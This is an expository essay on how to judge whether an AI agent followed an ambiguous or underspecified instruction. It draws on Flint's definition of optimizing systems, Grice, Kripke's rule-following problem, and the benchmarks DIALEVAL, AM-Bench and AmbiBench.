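# Judging whether an AI agent followed an instruction when its target depends on interpretation

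## Targets, perturbations and instructions

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that act on instructions in ordinary language, for example by moving files, editing code, sending messages or steering robot arms. People who use or study these agents want to know how often they do what they are told. This is easy to check for some instructions, but many others fit more than one outcome, and two competent people can disagree about whether the same finished job is what the instruction asked for. The judge then has to start with a *reading*, which is one definite interpretation of the instruction in its context, precise enough to settle which outcomes satisfy it. The *interpreter* is the one whose reading the judge uses. That could be the person who gave the instruction, an ordinary reader, the author of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), an evaluator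 or the agent itself.

A single success is weak evidence that a system is aiming at a target, because the system may have got lucky or the files may have happened to be in a convenient order. The evidence is stronger if the system still reaches the same target after someone disturbs its circumstances. This idea has a fairly exact form for simple systems, but that form needs some adjustment before it fits an agent that takes instructions.

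### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

In an essay on optimization, Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* purely by its behavior. Such a system tends to evolve from anywhere in a large set of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, towards a smaller set, the *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it ends up at the bottom wherever it is released. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. The definition doesn't require intentions, and Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system.

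His cleanest example is a short program that computes the square root of two by finding the minimum of $(x^2-2)^2$. It starts from an estimate of 1.0, calculates the slope there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. The slope is $4x(x^2-2)$, so with a step size of, say, 0.05, the estimate runs 1.0, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and on towards 1.414. If someone pauses the program with a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 1.9, the next two estimates are 1.288 and 1.376, and the program still finishes at the same value. Most software does not recover from this kind of change. Overwriting a random variable in a running web server, for example, will probably make it crash or return nonsense.

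Flint takes the basin here to be every number the variable can hold, which is slightly too broad, because the function has a second minimum at $-\sqrt{2}$. If the estimate is overwritten with −1, the program settles at −1.414. That counts as recovering from the perturbation if the target is any number whose square is two, but not if the target is the positive root, even though the program's behavior is the same in both cases.

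The target set also has to be small compared with the basin. Flint agrees that if every configuration counts as a target, the degree of optimization is zero, since the system cannot miss. Similarly, an agent told to "do something with these reports" will succeed nearly every time, so we learn almost nothing about the agent from its success rate.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that the clause about perturbations is strictly redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin amounts to a new starting point. A tester can therefore sample the same basin either by moving a file while an agent is at work or by starting a fresh run with the file already moved, as long as the agent's memory counts as part of the state.

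### When the target changes with the input

A *goal-conditioned agent* is one whose target changes with an input. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of one learning agent with many goals back to 1993. Researchers first trained a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each goal. Since 2015 they have mostly trained a single policy that chooses actions based on both the current state and the goal.

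For a simple case, suppose we set a thermostat to 18, 21 and 24 degrees in turn, and the room ends up as follows.

| Setting | Final temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18.1 | 0.1 |
| 21 | 20.9 | −0.1 |
| 24 | 24.0 | 0 |

Applying Flint's definition literally makes this look bad. The final temperatures span 5.9 degrees, and an observer who took the target to be "within half a degree of 21" would count only one of the three runs as reaching it. But the errors relative to the setting span only 0.2 degrees. *Goal-relative coordinates* describe each outcome by how far it is from that run's target, rather than by its raw state. In these coordinates, the three runs end in nearly the same place.

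Flint's definition allows for this. He uses a separate term, retargetability, for cases where a tiny change to a system leaves it an optimizing system but gives it a different target, and turning a dial is that kind of change. In a reply under the essay, he suggested treating such a device as a function from goals to systems, so that the thermostat at 18 and the thermostat at 24 each get their own test. The mathematics of goal-conditioned learning also accommodates a changeable goal, but does so by making the goal part of the state. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on training robot controllers, does this and holds the goal fixed for the length of a run. Treated this way, the thermostat has a single target set, the (temperature, setting) pairs in which the two numbers nearly match, and turning the dial does not change that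 set.

The three runs in the table show only that the room temperature tracks the dial. To show convergence, a tester would have to open a window at each setting, or start from a cold room and then a hot one. The tester must also decide which inputs count as setting the goal. Another commenter pointed out that you can make a thermostat heat a room further by turning up the dial or by tampering with the sensor so that it reads too low. The radiators respond the same way in both cases, but only the dial changes the target. If the tampering brings the room to 24 degrees while the dial is at 21, the room is three degrees above the target.

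Goal-relative coordinates can make any system look successful if the judge picks the target after seeing the outcome. A standard training method deliberately chooses targets this way. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) describes a simulated robot arm that is instructed to "reach the green cube" and reaches the blue one. The software relabels the failed run with the instruction "reach the blue cube", and the agent learns from it as a success. This works well for training, but a judge who did the same would give every agent a perfect score. The judge therefore has to choose an interpretation of the instruction without looking at where the runs ended.

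### The general form

Write $i$ for the instruction, $c$ for the context in which someone gives it (including the starting state) and $r$ for a reading. The reading maps the instruction and context to a target set:

$$T_r(i,c) = \{\,o : \text{outcome } o \text{ satisfies } i \text{ in } c \text{ under reading } r\,\}$$

An outcome here is the final state plus whatever history the instruction makes relevant. Colas and colleagues cite the instruction to open a yellow door after opening a purple one, where two open doors at the end do not settle the matter. For $n$ perturbed runs with outcomes $o_1, \ldots, o_n$, convergence under $r$ is the share that end in their target sets:

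$$C_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,o_k \in T_r(i_k, c_k)\,\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a run that ends in its set and 0 for one that does not. With a tolerance of half a degree, the thermostat scores three out of three. Where a distance $d$ to the target set exists, the judge can instead measure how far it falls during a run:

$$\Delta_k = d\big(s_k^{\text{start}},\, T_r(i_k,c_k)\big) - d\big(s_k^{\text{end}},\, T_r(i_k,c_k)\big)$$

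A room that starts at 15 degrees with the dial at 21 is 5.5 degrees below the lower edge of its target set. If it ends at 20.9 degrees, it is inside the set, and its distance from the set has fallen from 5.5 degrees to zero.

There are two measures because a commenter on Flint's essay objected that it never defines what it means to evolve *towards* a target. Either the system must reach the target set, or one needs a measure of closeness to tell whether it is approaching. The commenter added that anyone with a measure that ranks every configuration could drop the distinction between targets and other configurations and ask only whether the system moves up the ranking.

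The first half of this seems right. The share $C_r$ uses actual arrival and needs no distance, while $\Delta_k$ uses the other option and needs one. The second half is less persuasive for instructions, since people who ask for a job to be done generally want to know whether it was. But the commenter's example of travelling as fast as possible is a good one. That goal has no target set, because at any speed one could still go faster. "Make this summary as short as possible" has the same problem. A reading of it must add a cut-off, or the judge must compare lengths instead of deciding pass or fail.

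Judging an agent only by whether it reaches the target also has a drawback, because an agent that moves two of three files correctly scores zero, the same as one that deletes the folder.

### Why a number is easier than a sentence

The thermostat's setting and the outcome are both temperatures, so we can subtract one from the other. Robotics papers do the same with positions. For a numeric goal, Röder and colleagues convert the state $s$ into the same kind of quantity as the goal $g$, take the distance between them, and count the run a success if the distance is at most a threshold $\epsilon$. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to reward an agent when the goal is a state: an all-or-nothing reward for reaching it, or a penalty equal to the remaining distance. These correspond closely to the two measures above.

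None of this applies to "reach the green cube", because the sentence is not a position and no distance to it can be computed. For language instructions, Röder and colleagues therefore replace the distance with a condition $C(s, g_\ell)$, which is true if the state $s$ is one of the many that the instruction $g_\ell$ describes. Someone has to write that condition, and in their experiments it is true when the arm lightly touches the correct object without shifting either object much. This is a sensible reading of "reach", but leaving the cubes where they were is not part of the instruction's wording.

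Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair made up of a compact encoding of the goal and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. A dial setting comes with an obvious function, though an engineer had to decide once, when the device was made, where to put the sensor and how much error to allow. An instruction in words supplies only the encoding, so an interpreter has to supply the function for each new instruction.

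Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* that to reward an agent for following instructions, its designers need a full interpreter of the instruction language. They write $\Gamma(c)$ for the set of goal states that satisfy an instruction (their $c$ is the instruction, not the context), and note that this set is typically unknown. For "build an L-like shape from red blocks", they draw four correct arrangements, with the L in different places and orientations and irrelevant blue blocks scattered about.

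Their own experiments also needed an interpreter. In one task, an agent moves coloured blocks around a grid, following instructions such as to put a red circle above a blue square. The researchers noticed that this instruction was ambiguous, since a block in the top right corner may or may not be "above" one in the bottom left. By their own account, they arbitrarily decided that every such relation meant immediate adjacency. The agent they trained succeeded 99.5% of the time, which is $C_r$ for the adjacency reading. A run that left the circle two cells above the blue square counted as a failure, though many English speakers would have accepted it.

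Software can also interpret the instruction. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that take verbal instructions, describes a learned classifier that receives the initial state, the current state and the instruction, and predicts whether the robot has followed the instruction. The initial state matters for any instruction to move something, because the final state alone may not show what moved. Colas and colleagues also describe a system that turns a sentence into specific target features, so that one can again measure the distance to a target. In both designs, a trained model interprets the instruction, and its interpretation is harder to inspect than a written rule.

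### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

Instructions leave their targets open in several ways, which call for different remedies.

An instruction is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the word "bat" as an example. "Fetch the bat" has one target set containing sports equipment and another containing a small mammal, and the judge has to choose between them.

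*Underspecification* means that the instruction leaves out something needed to decide which outcomes are acceptable. The same entry gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who plans to visit "one of my sisters". The phrase has a single clear meaning, but that meaning does not settle which sister. If the instruction is "phone one of my sisters" and any sister will do, nothing is missing and all three calls are in the target set. But if the speaker needs the sister who has the spare key, the instruction lacks a detail that cannot be recovered by studying the word "sister".

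An instruction is *vague* when it uses a term with no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives a man of 180 cm as an example for "tall". If an agent is told to list the tall men in a file, it is unclear whether the borderline men belong in the target set, and the judge must draw a line or set them aside.

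The literature separates these categories less neatly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, because one vague expression corresponds to many more precise ones. Philosophers of language tend to use "ambiguity" more narrowly and don't apply it to every phrase with several permissible interpretations. A judge can keep the broad definition, because scoring depends on whether there is more than one target set to choose from.

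### An instruction with two targets

Suppose a user has a folder of reports open as a list and tells an agent, "Move the last three reports into the archive folder." "Last" could mean newest by date (reading A) or lowest in the displayed list (reading B). A linguist might say that "last" has one meaning here, at the end of some order, and that the context supplies the order. Either way, there are two target sets, and whose reading should count is a separate choice.

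How much the targets differ depends on the context, which is why $c$ appears in $T_r(i,c)$. If the list runs from oldest to newest, A and B pick out the same three files, and no test on that folder can tell the two readings apart. If it runs from newest to oldest and holds at least six reports, they have no file in common. If a tester re-sorts the list between runs, the change is a perturbation under reading A, because the target files stay the same and a competent agent should still find them. Under reading B, re-sorting changes the target, as turning the thermostat's dial does, and an agent that archives the same three files as before has missed it.

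## Choosing whose reading of the instruction counts

The judge can't tell from the folder of reports whether "last" means newest or lowest in the list, so the judge has to decide whose understanding of the word the test will use. The serious candidates are the person who gave the instruction, the conventional meaning of the sentence, a reasonable reader in the context, a reference specification, an individual evaluator and the agent itself.

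### What the speaker means and what the words mean

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by using it on a particular occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), he thought speaker meaning depends entirely on what the speaker intends.

The literal meaning of an instruction can differ from what the speaker means, even in an ordinary request like "Could you close the door?" Literally, this is a question about ability, and "yes" is a complete answer. But people usually close the door, because they can work out that the speaker is making a request. The target set contains truthful answers if we go by the words alone, but outcomes in which the door is shut if we go by the speaker's meaning. A robot that says "yes" and doesn't move has reached only the target set given by the words.

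Grice explained how hearers do this by proposing that people in a conversation expect each other to be cooperative, which includes being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. If a driver says she is low on gas and her passenger says there is a station around the corner, she will infer that he thinks it is open, because mentioning a closed station would be irrelevant. His sentence doesn't strictly imply that, so he can withdraw the suggestion without contradicting himself by adding that he doesn't know whether the station is open.

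A judge can roughly test whether a requirement comes from the instruction's words or its context by checking whether the user could cancel it without contradiction. A user could say "Move the last three reports into the archive folder, and I don't mind if you rename them", so any requirement to keep the file names comes from the context. "Move them, but leave them where they are" contradicts itself, so the requirement to change their location comes from the words.

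A speaker also doesn't mean everything she would like to happen. Under Grice's early analysis, a driver who flashes her lights to tell an oncoming driver that his are off must intend him to believe this, to recognize that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. If we extend this analysis to requests, it excludes private hopes. Someone who asks a robot to close the door might be delighted if it also turned up the heating, but she didn't mean that unless she intended the robot to recognize her wish.

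### Six possible interpreters

Suppose a room has two open doors, one to the corridor and one to a cupboard, and a user asks a household robot, "Could you close the door?" The robot pushes the corridor door until it touches the frame, but the latch doesn't catch. Whether the robot succeeded depends on who interprets the request.

The *instruction-giver* may have meant the cupboard, in which case the run failed. The best evidence is her answer to "which door?", preferably given before the run. The next best is her earlier messages and evident purpose. Her reading is the right one for a personal assistant, whose job is to do what this user asked. But she may never have thought about the latch, and if the judge asks her afterwards, she may decide what she meant when she already knows the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational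 agents*, cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Using her reading can also be unfair to the agent, because no robot could have known she meant the cupboard if she gave no sign of it.

A judge who goes by the *conventional meaning* of the sentence relies on grammar, dictionaries and common usage. This suits instructions that have to work without their author present, such as the published rules of a competition. It works badly here, because taken literally, the sentence required the robot to give the user an answer, and it gave none. Even if the judge accepts that "could you" is a conventional way to make a request, the words don't specify which door. Theorists also disagree about how much of a speaker's meaning depends on linguistic rules and how much on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry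 on Grice describes one side arguing that linguistic rules govern most of what he attributed to context, and another arguing that context plays a larger role than people generally recognize.

A *reasonable reader* knows the language and has the same evidence as the agent, such as the noise from the corridor. To find out how such readers take the instruction, the judge can show several people the request and the room, but not the outcome, and ask what would count as doing it. With a noisy corridor, most would probably pick the corridor door and not insist on the latch, so the run passes. This is the standard to use when the question is whether the agent did what anyone could fairly expect of it. However, reasonable readers may disagree, and a judge who asks nobody may call his own reading the reasonable one. Even when the run passes, the agent may have closed a different door from the one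 the user meant.

A *reference specification* is written down, so the evidence is easy to find. If it requires "corridor door latched, nothing else moved", the run fails. A specification is useful for comparing many agents because they all face the same standard. It works less well when its author has added requirements that neither the instruction's wording nor its context supports. Agents can't correct for this if they can't see the specification, as with AM-Bench, a benchmark that withholds it. A low score may then show only that the agent failed to guess what the author wanted.

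An *individual evaluator* provides evidence through their verdicts and explanations. Relying on one person makes sense if that person is the customer, or if the quality being judged is hard to write down, such as whether a eulogy is in good taste. But the same evaluator may accept an unlatched door one day and reject one another day. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

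Finally, the judge can use the reading of the *agent itself*. Having the robot state its reading before it acts helps diagnose failures. A robot that announces it will close the cupboard and then closes the corridor door has made a different mistake from one that announces the corridor door and closes it. But the agent's reading is a weak standard of success, because an agent that chooses its own target can choose an easy one.

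It is weaker still if the judge infers the agent's reading from the outcome, a relabelling trick that Röder and colleagues use for training. If the robot had knocked over a lamp, the judge would conclude that the robot took the instruction to mean knocking over the lamp. Every run then has $T_r(i_k,c_k)=\{o_k\}$, so $C_r = 1$ for any agent.

### Why behavior doesn't reveal the target

A more careful judge might infer the agent's reading from a long series of runs. The agent can then at least fail, because a later run can break the pattern. But a pattern of behavior fits more than one target, and two arguments show how serious this problem is.

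The first comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she is wrong, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives as follows:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

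Every sum she has done fits both functions, so her past answers can't show that she meant plus. The sceptic challenges her to find some other fact about herself that shows it. She might point to an instruction she has in mind, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. But the sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which also gives strange results for large heaps.

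She might then appeal to how she is disposed to answer, including for sums that nobody has asked her yet. But her dispositions are also finite, so the sceptic can define a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for her to add in her lifetime. Appealing to dispositions also can't account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means by "+", he means some non-standard function and 28 is correct. A judge who infers an agent's target from its behavior has the same problem, because any consistent mistake becomes part of the target.

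A finite record of behavior fits many rules. A judge of agents needs only this point, not the stronger conclusion of Kripke's sceptic that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word, which Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable". Suppose an agent has archived the three newest reports in each of forty folders. If nobody ever edited an old report, the agent's behavior fits both "newest by creation date" and "newest by modification date". It also fits "newest, unless the folder holds more than 57 files", if no folder was that large. This last rule is as contrived as Kripke's "quus", but people do mix up creation and modification dates.

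Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a complete record of an agent's behavior would not settle the question. They describe an agent using two parts. A *reward function* $R$ assigns a value to each action in each state, and so represents what the agent wants. A *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The agent's behavior is its policy $\pi$, and a planner and reward function fit it if $p(R) = \pi$.

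Even if an observer already knows the whole policy and the whole environment, and so has nothing left to learn by watching, for every policy and every reward function there is some planner that makes them fit. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. A robot that always closes the corridor door may be a competent robot that wants the corridor door closed, or a hopeless one that wants the cupboard closed.

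Armstrong and Mindermann study machines that learn what humans want by watching them, but their proof uses no facts about humans. One of their examples also applies directly to the agent's own reading. They pair a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. This pair fits any policy, and under it the agent always gets the maximum possible reward, so nothing it does counts as a mistake.

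### Recording the reading, simpler targets and new cases

Writing the reading down before the run stops the judge from fitting the target to the outcome, so the agent can fail. It doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, who can reinterpret the written words just as he reinterpreted "count". Judges face a mild version of this problem in practice. For example, a judge may write "the three newest reports" and then find that someone edited an old report yesterday, which the note leaves unclear whether to count as new. Adding "by creation date" fixes this, and marking a few sample outcomes as pass or fail in advance will fix some other gaps.

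Some philosophers reject the sceptic's claim that every note needs another note to interpret it. John McDowell denies that understanding an expression always requires interpreting it, and Alexander Miller, drawing on McDowell, argues that people trained in a practice can apply its rules directly. Other philosophers think this leaves the main question unanswered, but it is a fair description of how judges work. A judge who has written "by creation date" checks the creation dates without looking for a further rule about how to read "creation".

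Another reply is to prefer simpler targets. The definition of quus needs two cases where plus needs one, and David Lewis argued that this makes quus less eligible as something a person could mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following reports several objections. Paul Boghossian, for instance, sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and the properties that figure in laws of nature. People also seem to know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses for simplicity.

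Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more damaging objection to inferring what an agent wants. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them both. Useless pairs are among the simplest, because one can build them directly from the policy. One such pair is a planner that ignores its reward function and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any pair also gives a pair with about the same complexity and identical behavior, but the opposite reward function. They argue less formally that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to describe human biases in detail. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which any chosen description is short.

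These results concern choosing a planner and a reward function together. If the judge assumes that the agent is competent, only the targets are left to compare, and preferring the simpler one works better. This rules out "newest, unless the folder holds more than 57 files". But it doesn't help the judge choose between creation date and modification date, which are about equally simple, and it will sometimes lead to the wrong target, because a user may have meant "the newest, except drafts".

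The most useful reply to the sceptic is to test new cases where the candidate readings differ. Asking for 68 + 57 separates plus from quus, and a folder containing a recently edited old report can separate the two dates. The sceptic can always invent another rule that fits all the results so far, so testing will never leave only one reading. In practice, the tests only need to separate the readings that somebody would seriously defend.

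New cases still leave the agent's competence in question. Suppose the agent archives the old report that someone edited yesterday. It may have understood "newest" as most recently modified, or it may have meant to use the creation date but read the wrong column. To choose between these explanations, the judge has to assume something about the agent's abilities. The judge might assume, for example, that the agent can read creation dates here because it reads them correctly when someone asks for them by name. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions* and argue that no amount of observation can supply them. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

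This matters much less to a judge who has chosen someone else's reading. If the test uses creation date because that is what the user meant, the run failed, whatever the agent was trying to do. The judge can score the run without knowing the agent's aim, but would need to know it to explain the failure.

### Whether the choice of target is arbitrary

One commenter on Flint's essay objected to the general idea of a target set. The commenter argued that, in practice, whether a system seems to be optimizing depends mostly on whether the states it moves towards feel like a natural class to the observer. This depends on what the observer has seen before. For example, an accountant may recognize three files that an agent has moved as the unpaid invoices, while someone who knows nothing about the accounts sees three unrelated files and no sign of a target.

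This seems to correctly describe someone who watches a system and then looks for a pattern in the results. Preferring simpler descriptions won't fully remove the dependence on the observer either. Another commenter suggested using Occam's razor to choose how to describe a system's possible states, but expected the answer to still depend on the observer's starting assumptions.

Whether an agent followed an instruction depends on how the instruction is read, but that doesn't make the verdict arbitrary. A train passenger's speed is also relative, because she is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Once someone has said which is meant, her speed is a matter of fact, and a person who gives it as 40 km/h is wrong. Similarly, if the reading is "the three reports with the latest creation dates are in the archive folder", anyone can check the dates and the folder,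 even someone to whom those three files look like a random selection.

Even Kripke's sceptic accepts this kind of conditional. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agrees that if the person meant plus, then 125 is the only correct answer to 68 + 57, and that if she meant quus, the answer is 5. He disputes whether anything makes it true that she meant one and not the other. A judge who states the reading supplies the "if" part of the conditional. The sceptic could go on to doubt whether the words of the stated reading mean anything definite, but that doubt would apply equally to the words of the commenter's objection, so it gives us no special reason to distrust judgments about instructions.

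Stating a reading doesn't settle every case. If the reading is "the folder is tidy", some outcomes will be borderline, and there may be no fact about whether they satisfy it. Stating a reading also doesn't make it a good choice. A company that wants to know whether its customers got what they asked for will learn little from scoring runs against a specification the customers never saw, however objective the scoring is. That objection is about whether the reading suits the company's purpose, which people can debate using evidence.

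### DIALEVAL's average human

Some evaluation systems are explicit about whose reading counts. In *DIALEVAL*, Basta and Kaafar (2026) use two copies of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether other models have followed instructions. The first copy splits the instruction into separate requirements and labels each as content, format, style, logic or number. The second decides whether the response meets each requirement. Basta and Kaafar prompt the second copy to "match your judgments to how an average human would evaluate the same response".

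This is close to the reasonable reader standard, with a language model estimating what that reader would think. The strictness depends on the label, because Basta and Kaafar hold that people accept paraphrases of content but want exact numbers. If the requirement is to "include the value 42", a response containing "approximately 42" passes under the content label and fails under the number label. The copy that assigns the labels therefore fixes part of the interpretation before the other copy receives the requirement.

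One of their examples shows how much that step can affect a score. The instruction was to change a sentence from the first person to the third and keep its meaning, "but you can paraphrase it or expand it" to improve it. GPT-4 changed the pronouns correctly and nothing else. The system had turned the remark about paraphrasing into two requirements: that the response include some paraphrase or expansion, and that the prose improve. It marked both as failed, so the response scored 0.50. "You can" normally gives permission, and I suspect most people would have passed a response that didn't use it.

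Basta and Kaafar checked the system against human judgments using 50 instructions from an earlier benchmark, INFOBENCH, with responses from four models and verdicts from three annotators on each. They report 90.38% accuracy against the annotators' majority, compared with 86.92% for INFOBENCH's own automated judge. Accuracy here measures how close the system's overall score for a response is to the human score. The system can therefore count as accurate when it and the annotators both find that a response met half of its requirements, even if they differ on which half.

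In 68% of the cases where the system disagreed with the majority of annotators, the annotators had also disagreed with each other. Basta and Kaafar take this as a sign that the cases were ambiguous, which is plausible. It also means that the prompt's "average human" standard is least definite where it is most needed, because when three annotators are split, one changed vote can reverse the majority.

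## Checking whether the instruction settles the target

Choosing an interpreter doesn't always produce a single reading. For example, reasonable readers may defend reading "the last three reports" as either the newest three or the lowest three in the list. The judge needs to check whether the instruction has more than one defensible reading before scoring any runs.

### Listing the readings

The judge can work through three steps:

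1. Write down every reading that a competent person might defend.
2. For each pair of readings, describe a situation in which they require different outcomes.
3. Check whether anything in the context rules out one of the readings.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a request to a film database, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. A horror film that cost 5 million belongs in the results only if the budget applies to thrillers alone. If every horror film in the database cost 20 million, both readings would give the same results, and the judge could score the run without choosing between them. If the user has just explained that she is studying films that cost exactly 20 million, the budget applies to both genres. A judge who has chosen to score by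 the instruction-giver's reading can also ask her which she meant.

An underspecified instruction may have no competing meanings to write down, so the judge has to start from possible outcomes. The judge can imagine two finished jobs that differ in one respect, such as calls to two different sisters, and ask whether the user might accept one and reject the other. For a vague term, the judge can imagine a borderline outcome, like a list of tall men that includes someone who is 180 cm.

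A person working alone will probably miss some readings. Saparina and Lapata point out that when annotators answer the same question differently, their disagreement reveals several readings with little effort. Using questions with several known answers, they trained a small language model to list readings, each with its answer. The training rewarded the model for covering the known answers to ambiguous questions and for not adding spurious answers to clear ones.

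The trained model found at least one valid reading for 92.4% of the ambiguous questions in a test set of database requests, but found every valid reading for only 74.1%. On another set, which it had not trained on, it found every valid reading for 49.1%. It also invented readings. On clear questions about a passage of text, only 40.7% of its answers matched the accepted answer. A model's list of readings gives the judge a useful start, but someone still has to add missing readings and remove invalid ones.

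Saparina and Lapata also had people check 172 of the model's pairs. Three annotators judged whether the reading in each pair explained its answer, and about nine in ten of their judgments were positive. They did not assess whether anyone would plausibly mean the reading, which a judge also has to check, because a reading can fit its outcome and still be far-fetched. For example, the reading "the three reports that come last alphabetically" picks out three definite files, but few people would mean it unless the list was sorted by name.

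### AM-Bench and the complete specification

Benchmark designers sometimes leave an instruction unsettled on purpose to see how agents respond. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment discussed here. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a complete version and six weakened variants. Each variant either leaves out or makes ambiguous one of three things: the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do.

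Huang and colleagues ran five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that assemble what a model sees and manage its use of tools. They ran each combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total. They scored each run for completion (it produced the required result by the required steps) and compliance (it broke none of the task's constraints). A run succeeded only if it met both criteria.

| Version | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) |
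|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Huang and colleagues scored all seven versions of a task against the same complete specification, including requirements that the agent never saw. Averaged across the ambiguous and missing variants, gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 points. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but cut compliance by 73.0. Because of how the tasks were scored, these drops don't by themselves show that agents are poor at working out goals or careless about rules.

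In the complete version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must "pick a suitable summary" of the file. Most people would say that an agent that writes a good paragraph about the file's contents has followed this instruction, but it fails because the specification requires a line count. In the version with a missing goal, the agent learns where the file is and what it must not touch, but not what to do.

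An agent can also fail by doing what the request encourages. In another task, the agent must find meeting times and draft an invitation. The complete version of the request forbids opening certain protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing constraints omits this ban and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens a protected profile because of that wording still fails on compliance. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the variants under instructions that allowed such wording, and Huang and colleagues reviewed them.

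Suppose $i$ is the complete instruction, $i'$ is the weakened one and $r$ is the benchmark author's reading. The agent receives $i'$, but the score depends on whether its outcome is in $T_r(i,c)$. The figures therefore measure how often agents reach the author's original target without some of the information about it. This helps a user who has a definite result in mind and wants to know how leaving something out affects the chance of getting it. But it doesn't show how well the agents followed the instructions they received. Some agents stopped to ask a question, which may have been right, but nobody replied, so those runs usually remained incomplete.

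One defence of the compliance score is that a sensible agent avoids private credentials without being told to. This is fair for some of the hidden rules, which a reasonable reader would infer from context, but the score doesn't separate them from rules that only the author could have known. The defence is weaker still in the meeting task, because the user can cancel a requirement that comes from context, and the invitation to use the material seems to do that.

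The same problem affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates on the complete versions, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the six variants. Success rates alone don't show whether these two models handle unclear instructions less well or more often choose reasonable outcomes that the author didn't have in mind.

### AmbiBench and hidden choices

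Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, tested phone agents on 240 tasks at four levels of clarity. They illustrate the levels with a McDonald's order:

- Detailed: the user describes the whole order and the steps for placing it in the app.
- Standard: the user asks for a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, but leaves the steps to the agent.
- Incomplete: the user asks for a Filet-O-Fish meal and doesn't mention the drink.
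- Ambiguous: the user asks for a hamburger meal.

The last two are both cases of underspecification as defined earlier, because "a hamburger meal" has one clear meaning that many meals fit.

AutoGLM and MobileAgentV2 can't ask the user questions, and both failed all the Ambiguous tasks, although AutoGLM succeeded on 65.2% of the Detailed ones. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that agents need to interact with users when instructions are unclear.

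The design of the benchmark explains much of this result. Sun and colleagues follow what they call the Forced Non-Default Principle, under which any detail that an instruction might omit must differ from the app's default. If the app defaults to Coke, the hidden requirement is Coke Zero. They have a good reason for this rule, since an agent could otherwise pass by accepting every default without finding out what the user wanted. But under the rule, an agent also fails for making the choice that many customers would have been happy with. An agent that cannot ask the user can pass only by luck, so the zeros are weak evidence of how sensible its guesses were.

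Sun and colleagues also reran Incomplete tasks on which an agent called Fairy had succeeded, this time without letting it ask questions. Its success rate fell from 100% to zero, though it still met 23.8% of the individual requirements. This confirms that Fairy had needed to ask questions to find the hidden choices, but it doesn't show that a user without strong preferences would have rejected the results.

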